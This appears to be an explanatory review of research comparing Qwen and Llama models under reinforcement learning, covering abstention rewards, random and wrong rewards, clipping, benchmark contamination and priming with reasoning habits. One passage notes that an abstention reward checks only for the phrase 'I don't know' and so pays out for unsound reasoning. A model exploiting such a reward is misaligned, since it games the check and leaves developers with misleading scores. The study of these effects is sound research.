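# Whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to abstain: Qwen and Llama compared

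## Abstention, reinforcement learning and the two model families

A language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because the question has none, the premises do not determine one, or the model does not know it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses, a program scores them, and a training update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming. Much of the public research on it uses two model families that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

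The two families respond differently to reinforcement learning. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size in the same way. The Qwen model improved substantially on mathematics tests, while the Llama model gained little and got worse on one. This does not show that the families also differ in how well they learn to abstain, because solving a problem and recognising that a problem has no solution are different skills.

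### Three reasons to abstain

In one math problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that ran from 1 to 69. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) removes the starting number from the problem, so four lists fit and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40.

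The paper shows two responses from the same model to a problem about a list of numbers. After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, the model assumed that the list held 18 numbers, worked out that it ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. The arithmetic is right, but nothing in the problem supports the assumption. After training that also included unanswerable problems, the model wrote that both the first number and the length of the list were unknown, and answered "I don't know." This response also contains a mistake, because it says there are infinitely many possibilities when there are four. Such a mistake doesn't reduce the reward in training, because the scoring program checks only whether the final answer contains the phrase "I don't know." An abstention can therefore be rewarded even if the reasoning is unsound.

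The shortened blackboard problem has no determinate answer, so more knowledge would not help anyone solve it. Shi and colleagues produced such problems in five ways: deleting a needed fact, making a needed fact vague, imposing impossible conditions, asking about an object the problem never mentions, and removing the question.

A question can also be clear when the premises do not determine its answer. Suppose every violinist in an orchestra owns a car, and Ana owns a car. Ana either is or is not a violinist, but the premises are compatible with both, so the correct response is that neither conclusion follows. If a test offers "undetermined" as an option, abstaining here is the right answer to a logic question.

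A model may also need to abstain because it doesn't know the answer. One model may have learned in training what year a small railway station opened, while another did not. Every model should abstain on the blackboard problem and the question about Ana, but whether a model should abstain on the railway station question depends on what it knows. This makes it harder to compare model families on questions of missing knowledge.

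Experiments often test only one of these reasons, and the tests' labels can be misleading. Shi and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems without determinate answers, then tested them on sets including SelfAware, which has 1,032 factual questions. One of these is where all aliens are located, which nobody knows. Abstaining on it shows that a model can identify an unanswerable question, but this is only weak evidence that the model can identify which ordinary facts it lacks.

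### How reinforcement learning changes a model

The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each response. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a stored solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated cycle of sampling the model's responses to a prompt, giving each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. Each sampled response is called a rollout.

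*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the RLVR algorithm that recurs most in comparisons of Qwen and Llama, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect for a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, response i receives the advantage

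$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. In the common case, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, and a negative one pushes it down. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can go, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

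In a group of eight responses, two of them correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Only how a response compares with the others for its prompt matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason for sampling many responses per prompt.

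Suppose one of the six unsuccessful responses was "I don't know." Like the five wrong answers, it scores 0 and has an advantage of −0.58. The update therefore discourages abstaining exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer. In a training set of only solvable problems, abstention never scores above 0. One remedy is a ternary reward, which scores abstention between a correct and a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues instead mixed in unanswerable problems and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those.

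Their reward can only work if the model sometimes abstains. If two of eight responses to the blackboard problem say "I don't know," GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73, and abstention grows. If none of the eight does, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model doesn't change. (Shi and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that has no group average but also learns only from responses the model has produced.) The model doesn't change when all eight responses succeed, either. Developers choose training problems to avoid such groups. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe limiting the reinforcement learning of their mathematics models to problems on which an earlier version of the model had got between two and five of eight responses right.

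A response that the model never samples thus gets no direct reinforcement. Clay and colleagues tested this with an artificial target, giving models a reward of 1 for producing a fixed quotation from a film. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% after (7B stands for seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model). The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10.0%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and training left it at zero. When the researchers first taught Qwen3-8B the quotation by example, so that it appeared in 42.8% of samples, the same reinforcement learning took it to 100%. The earlier training therefore failed because Qwen3-8B produced the quotation too rarely to be rewarded, even though it was capable of learning it.

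There are indirect ways around the obstacle. A graded reward can lead a model towards a response that it does not yet give. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.92% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.2% with a reward of 1 or 0, and to 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps. It is less clear how to give partial credit for "I don't know". Abstention may also spread from one prompt to another, since the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A model rewarded for abstaining on one problem may start to abstain on problems where it never had.

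Part of a model's starting probability of abstaining can come from the prompt. Shi and colleagues appended to every question an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Nothing in the prompt suggested the film quotation in the quotation experiment, so it is risky to apply that experiment's numerical thresholds to abstention, even though the mechanism is the same.

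### Where the starting probabilities come from

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different kinds of response before reinforcement learning begins. The prior results from all of the model's earlier training, which usually has three stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Mid-training follows, using less data that is more carefully selected. Wang and colleagues note that the term has no agreed definition. They describe it as a stage between pre-training and post-training that changes the quality and mix of the data for a particular purpose, often by adding more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The model at this point is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests.

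Instruction tuning adds the habit of abstaining. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of requests with good responses, and then often use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on pairs of better and worse responses. The examples usually include some responses that decline the request. An instruction-tuned model may therefore start reinforcement learning with a tendency to abstain that its base model lacks.

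Data added late in pre-training can matter a great deal in small models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a trial in which Meta added the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pre-training. The 8B model's scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B model's scores barely changed. Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses models closer in size to the 8B model.

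### What the developers disclose

The main public sources on the models that recur in this research are their developers' own reports: Meta's on Llama 3, Yang and colleagues' on Qwen2.5-Math, and the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Models | Sizes | Pre-training data | Mathematics and reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | 18 trillion tokens | Data from Qwen2.5-Math and synthetic text; no proportions |
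| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B, 7B, 72B | Over 1 trillion tokens on top of Qwen2.5 | Web text, code, exam questions, synthetic problems with solutions; no proportions |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | 36 trillion tokens | A "reasoning stage" of about 5 trillion tokens; no proportions |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | About 15 trillion tokens | 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code |

The disclosed figures do not establish that Qwen models have seen more mathematics than Llama models, which is a popular explanation of the gap between the families. Mathematics and reasoning make up a quarter of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, or 3.75 trillion. That is more than three times the lower bound that Yang and colleagues give for Qwen's specialised mathematics corpus, and the Qwen team do not publish the mathematics share for the general Qwen2.5 models. The base models do start far apart on MATH, where the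 Qwen team report 49.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20.5 for Llama 3 8B.

The form of the data may explain more than the amount. Meta's team describe pipelines that extract mathematical pages from the web. Yang and colleagues also collected web pages, but they had earlier Qwen models extract, refine and write question-and-answer pairs on a large scale as well. For Qwen3, the Qwen team had Qwen2.5 models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. A base model trained on many problems followed by solutions has, in effect, already been trained on the task that reinforcement learning later rewards.

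Qwen has also been trained to always give an answer. Yang and colleagues built some of its fine-tuning data from synthetic problems that had no reference solution, using the answer that most sampled responses agreed on. If one of these problems was unanswerable, this method could attach a confident answer to it. The report does not record how often that happened.

Meta is more explicit than the Qwen team about training a model to abstain. Its team wanted Llama 3 to refuse questions that the model was unsure about. They took a passage from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers, which Llama 3 then judged against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative and consistently wrong, the team had the model write a refusal and trained it on that. The refusals therefore depend on what the particular model gets wrong. The method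 targets missing knowledge and does not address blackboard problems or undecided syllogisms.

The Qwen reports describe no comparable step. The fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5 includes mathematics, coding, tables and 70,000 new logical reasoning questions. The Qwen team also told the people and programs that rated responses for the reward model to value truthfulness. For Qwen3, the team mentions rewards that discourage invented content when the model answers from retrieved documents. The training data surely includes some examples of declining to answer, but the reports don't show how many or for what kinds of questions.

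No report on either family gives the most relevant quantity, which is how much of the training text consists of unanswerable problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in pre-training explain the behaviour they saw, but they call the details "opaque." Outsiders can sample from a model and count how often it abstains, but they cannot trace the count back to the training data.

### Neither family is one model

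The names "Qwen" and "Llama" each cover models with quite different training. The models that recur are Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B, Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B, the smaller Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, some as base models and some in instruction-tuned form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a Qwen2.5 base model trained on a further trillion tokens of mathematics. The Qwen team post-trained the smaller Qwen3 models, including the released Qwen3-8B, to imitate larger ones instead of putting them through the full sequence of reinforcement learning stages, so Qwen3-8B's behaviour comes partly from a 32B or 235B teacher.

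Llama's documentation is also incomplete. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists Llama 3 models from version 3 to 3.3 and from 1B to 405B parameters, but Meta's report gives results only for three sizes of version 3.1. It doesn't include results for Llama-3.2-3B, the model in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the 25% share of mathematics and reasoning may not apply to that model.

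Priors can differ as sharply within a family as between families. In the film quotation experiment, Qwen2-7B had a usable starting probability, but the newer, slightly larger Qwen3-8B did not. Differences in instruction tuning can also confound the comparison between families. Shi and colleagues trained two Qwen base models, one instruction-tuned Qwen model and one instruction-tuned Llama model. A difference between a Qwen base model and the Llama model could come from the family or from the instruction tuning, so only the two instruction-tuned models can be compared fairly.

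Much of this work uses models from 2024, and both families now have newer generations. The Qwen team's May 2025 report on Qwen3 compares it with two of Meta's Llama 4 models, Scout (109 billion parameters) and Maverick (402 billion). Both are far larger than the 3B and 8B models that academic groups can train repeatedly, which is probably one reason Llama 3 remains the standard comparison.

### The question in two parts

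The gap between Qwen and Llama in mathematics would carry over to abstention only if the two families' priors also differed for abstention. A model can have a strong prior for working through algebra and almost none for saying that a problem is missing a number needed to solve it. The evidence on mathematics, including the gains that some Qwen models make even from random rewards, does not measure abstention.

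Even if Qwen and Llama models start with different probabilities of abstaining, that difference might not determine how often they abstain after training. Once a model abstains often enough for the reward to affect its training, the share of unanswerable problems in the training set, the size of the reward or the wording of the prompt could matter more than the model's origin. A comparison therefore has to establish both whether the initial difference exists and whether it persists after training that rewards abstention.

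## Experiments with random and wrong rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards on ten models. Some Qwen models became much better at mathematics, while Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse. Researchers have since proposed several conflicting explanations of what makes Qwen different.

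### Gains without correct answers

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each problem. The runs differed only in the rule for scoring each response 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
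| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

To test wrong rewards, Shao and colleagues kept the training problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. They suspect that this reward still carries some information, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones and a response must contain a readable final answer to match. A random reward depends on neither the answer nor its format, so its 21.4-point gain is the hardest result to explain.

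The chance of a random reward had little effect on the final gain. Runs in which each response had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward all gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one in 60 groups of 16 responses includes one that is rewarded, and the other groups have no effect on the model.

The ten models were two Qwen2.5-Math models, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which researchers have also trained to abstain, gained from random rewards more slowly than the 7B model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. The OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with true rewards. The Llama models gained little accuracy from the spurious rewards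 or lost some.

Even for Qwen2.5-Math, the gains depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to the 7B model's score. On AIME 2025, which was released after all ten models, every reward other than the true one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points on such a short test may not be meaningful.

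### Clipping and reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues point out that a strong model's high share of correct responses does not explain why coin-toss rewards improve it. The coin toss does mostly reward correct responses, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so every group with a rewarded response also has penalised ones. Most of the penalised responses are correct too, so the two effects cancel on average.

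They propose instead that the explanation is clipping, the rule that limits how far one round of training can move the model. In their experiments, GRPO makes eight updates from each batch of responses. For each token, it tracks the ratio R of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the response. With the limit ε set at 0.2, a rewarded token gets no further push upwards once R exceeds 1.2, and a penalised token gets no further push downwards once R falls below 0.8.

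Under random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel while R stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that band, clipping removes one of them. The average update is then

$$
\mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{cases}
+\nabla R & \text{if } R < 1-\varepsilon\\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le R \le 1+\varepsilon\\
-\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1+\varepsilon
\end{cases}\right]
$$

where μ is a positive number and ∇R is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the token more likely. The formula describes a pull back into the band. A token that has become much more likely gets pushed down, and one that has become much less likely gets pushed up.

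Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes this token down. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the band runs from 0.016 to 0.024, and a small change takes it outside. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping concentrates a model on whatever it already tends to write.

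Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its MATH-500 responses and then predicted the program's output, although it could not run code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with between 28% and 35% for responses in ordinary language (the paper gives different figures in different places). Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

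Shao and colleagues also induced the habit without training, by starting each response with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code for these problems unprompted, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. On this account, clipping affects both families in the same way, but only Qwen2.5-Math has a common habit that helps when strengthened.

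The test of the clipping theory is less conclusive. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and the average probability of the model's tokens stopped rising. But the results without clipping varied widely between runs, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. Two other ways of avoiding clipping gave steadier results, but they cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the missing gain could partly reflect less training. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but proposed clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

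Code explains only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement. When Shao and colleagues gave the wrong-answer reward only to responses without Python, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before, but less on harder tests. Rewarding the model for not repeating itself also improved its scores.

### Remembered test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. To check, they gave models the beginning of a problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears. It completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

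The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B very likely trained on the MATH-500 problems, because it can reproduce more than half of their endings. It reproduced none of the endings on newer tests, so it isn't just good at guessing how mathematics problems end. That result also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the gains mostly disappear on AIME 2025.

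Contamination on this scale makes MATH-500 a poor measure of Qwen's ability, but it doesn't prove that random rewards work by helping the model recall memorized answers. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and held back 300 for testing. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, although even with correct rewards it did not surpass the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training.

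This comparison changes more than contamination. The model trains on long arithmetic expressions instead of varied word problems. Wu and colleagues also changed the correct reward to give partial credit for close answers, because answers with many decimals rarely match exactly. Random rewards might fail here because a change of method can help less on this task.

The memory account also relies on the clipping mechanism from Shao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues argue that the tokens of a remembered answer have high probabilities, so clipping lets those probabilities rise unopposed. If clipping is too weak to produce the gains, the contamination would still be real, but something else would have to explain how training with random rewards leads the model to retrieve the answers.

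*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for that retrieval inside the network. It identifies two groups of layers, which it names the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, and argues that they switch the model from reasoning to recall. This claim is more specific than the completion test can support, because it concerns what happens inside the model after training. The paper's weakness is how it picks the remembered questions. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question that the model got right by switching to Python, or by putting its answer in the right format, would also meet that definition.

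### The effect of the chat template

Part of the improvement may come from a starting score lowered by the chat template, which wraps a question in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and had no instruction tuning with such a template. Wu and colleagues found that it solved 72.2% of MATH-500 without the template and 50.6% with it.

In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to about 71%. The untrained model scores at least as high without the prompt template, so random rewards may have done little more than help the model cope with an unfamiliar prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had less lost performance to recover, since its template lowered its score only from 43.6% to 38.8%.

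Shao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity themselves. When they put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem, the untrained Qwen model scored 68.8%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least outperform better prompting alone.

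The template effect doesn't rule out memory or code as the source of the gain, because the template may suppress either one. When given only 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 20.2% of MATH-500 problems with the template and 53.6% without it. Learning to work around the template could therefore also restore the model's access to remembered problems.

### Is clipping too weak?

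In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both the clipping account and the idea that contamination limits the effect to Qwen. They calculate an upper bound on how much clipping can change the training objective. The bound shrinks as the updates get smaller and as fewer tokens reach the upper clipping limit. They conclude that clipping does not provide a meaningful learning signal under random rewards.

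The bound alone does not settle this, because its constants are divided by the smallest probability the model gives to any token, which can be tiny in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Unless the updates are extremely small, the bound is consistent with a large effect as well as a small one.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes a model's output less varied and more confident, which matches the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. The two groups disagree about whether this change improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that reducing variety is not enough on its own to do so, which is plausible because a model can also become more confident in a bad method.

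Their alternative explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. If a model gets 12 of 16 responses right, a coin toss will reward about two of the four wrong ones. If it gets only four right, the coin toss will reward about six of the 12 wrong ones, so the stronger model receives less encouragement for its mistakes. This explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but it is less clear why they would improve it, since the coin toss also penalises more of its correct responses.

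Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, which is the best evidence for this account. If the effect occurs in Llama, neither a Python habit nor Qwen's memory of MATH-500 can fully explain it. However, their experiments include distilled models, which developers train to imitate another model's responses. A gain in a distilled Llama could come from reasoning habits learned from the other model, so it would be weak evidence about the Llama that Meta released.

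The experiments are also hard to compare directly. Chen and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion parameters, while Shao and colleagues' ten models had at most 8 billion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that the competing studies use different models, prompts and clipping, and considers the question open. Chen and colleagues themselves cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

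A newer experiment suggests that the quality of a model's responses is not the only factor. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average.

### Tasks on which Llama also gains

A model's strength can vary by task. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that studied contamination, compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic. It judged how well a model suits a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. By this measure, only Qwen suits mathematics, but both models suit the Operation and Counterfactual sections of KOR-Bench, a benchmark that aims to test reasoning independently of prior knowledge.

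The table gives each model's accuracy before training and the change in percentage points after training with each reward.

| Model and test | Before (%) | True | Random | Wrong answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |
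| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | +62.4 | +13.6 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4 | +2.4 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

The Operation results show that Llama can benefit from spurious rewards. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because neither model could complete any Operation problem when given its beginning. The gains seem to depend on the pairing of model and task, so the finding that Qwen gains and Llama doesn't applies more to mathematics than to the two families in general.

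The results also count against the code account. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 responses, but was right in only 39.9% of responses with code and 61.5% without it. If random rewards strengthen a model's most common behavior, they should have held this model back, but in *Mirage or Method?* it gained 16.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because *Mirage or Method?* used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, and its prompts may have produced less code.

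But suitability does not predict the gains very well either. Llama was already right on 86.4% of the Counterfactual questions, yet spurious rewards barely helped or did harm. True rewards added only 2.4 points there, so the model may have had little room to improve. Qwen is a clearer exception, because it gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the paper classes as unsuited to both models. Pass@k also measures only whether a model can reach the answer, so it doesn't explain how random rewards make the answer more frequent.

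Part of the explanation, according to Mao and colleagues, is that the prompt can elicit a useful way of working even when the reward has no information. They trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that replaced the mathematics question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy never rose above 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The best of 32 runs overstates what random rewards usually achieve, but the contrast is hard to attribute to remembered questions, since the training prompts contained none.

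### What this implies for abstention

The rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, *Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Mirage or Method?* depended on the answer, its format, the model's confidence or chance, and none singled out abstention. The tests scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so the published scores can't be used to tell whether training changed how often a model abstained.

The rewards would also affect abstention differently. True rewards on solvable problems discourage abstention, whereas a random reward is as likely for an abstention as for any other response. An "I don't know" in the answer box would earn a format reward of 1. A fall in abstention after ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore no reason to expect the same fall after training with random or format rewards.

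If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, random rewards should strengthen whichever response is already common. A model that answers almost every unanswerable problem would become even more likely to answer, while one that usually abstains might abstain more. Someone could test this by training Qwen and Llama models with random rewards and counting abstentions before and after. The result would show which behaviour each model tends towards, but not how well it learns from a reward for abstaining, because a random reward doesn't favour abstention.

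Contamination is a more practical concern. If an unanswerable problem was made by deleting a fact from a published one, a model that remembers the original could fill in the fact and answer the old question. Its score would then depend on its memory as well as its willingness to abstain.

Wu and colleagues came close to testing this by accident when they shortened MATH-500 problems. Given a chat template and only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the original answer 20.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.6%. Each figure is a little over a quarter of that model's score on the complete problems, so the gap between the models could reflect mathematical ability as much as memory. Some shortened problems may also still be solvable, and Wu and colleagues did not count how often either model pointed out that something was missing.

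The final version of *Spurious Rewards*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls. Such controls would also be useful in abstention research. If a Qwen model abstains more after training with a reward for abstention, a matching run with random rewards would show how much of the increase depends on that reward. Repeating both runs on Llama would show whether this amount differs between the families.

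## Experiments that change what a model learned before reinforcement learning

Released Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which differences matter. A better test changes one part of a single model's earlier training, then applies the same reinforcement learning to each version. In such experiments, altered Llama models have responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen models of the same size, at least on mathematics and number puzzles.

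### Four habits in a number game

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) chose this game because it depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge. They trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on it in the same way, for 250 steps of PPO. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer received 0, and the right format added a bonus of 0.1.

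Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles, and it finished at about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had useful habits for reinforcement learning to strengthen. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count four such habits in the responses. Verification means comparing a result with the target, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high." Backtracking means dropping a failed approach and trying another. Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate result to aim for. Backward chaining means working back from the target, such as by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and then looking for a way to make 8.

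Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size but still rarely backtracked. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the models differ in other ways too.

### Teaching Llama the habits

To test whether these habits cause improvement during reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models briefly, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote sets of 1,000 solutions to Countdown puzzles in prescribed styles. One set used all four habits, one used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other habit. After priming with these sets, Llama improved greatly during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded Qwen.

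Priming also makes responses longer, which gives a model more room to compute. To control for this, Gandhi and colleagues made one set of examples with empty reasoning and another with placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning. Llama models primed on either set finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as the unprimed model. The empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with. A thousand examples were enough to remove useful habits as well as create them.

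In a further control, every solution in the priming set used the four habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did as well after priming on this set as on the original, so its gains must have come from the habits and not from correct answers.

During reinforcement learning, the Llama model primed with all four habits came to use verification and backtracking more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. A habit present at the start of training can therefore still decline if it contributes little to the reward.

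Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the amount of backtracking in the priming examples. They started from instruction-tuned models and used a search program to write the examples, each with a set number of wrong turns. The table gives accuracy on Countdown after priming and reinforcement learning.

| Wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
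|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |

The priming data mattered far more than the model family. Adding one wrong turn to the data raised the 3B Qwen model's score by 31 points and the Llama model's by 25, while their best scores differed by 7 points. The best amount of backtracking depended on the task. Each model did best with five or ten wrong turns on Sudoku, and with none on a simpler task, working out the rule that transforms a row of numbers.

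The examples also had to match their puzzles. When Cai and colleagues shuffled them so that each puzzle came with the reasoning for a different one, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. Apparently, a model can learn from a failed attempt at the right puzzle, but not from text that only has the form of reasoning.

### Do more habits mean better results?

In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 mathematics problems under five different instructions, such as to reason first, make a plan or write code. All five versions beat the untrained model on average across five benchmarks, but how often a version used the four habits did not correlate well with its performance.

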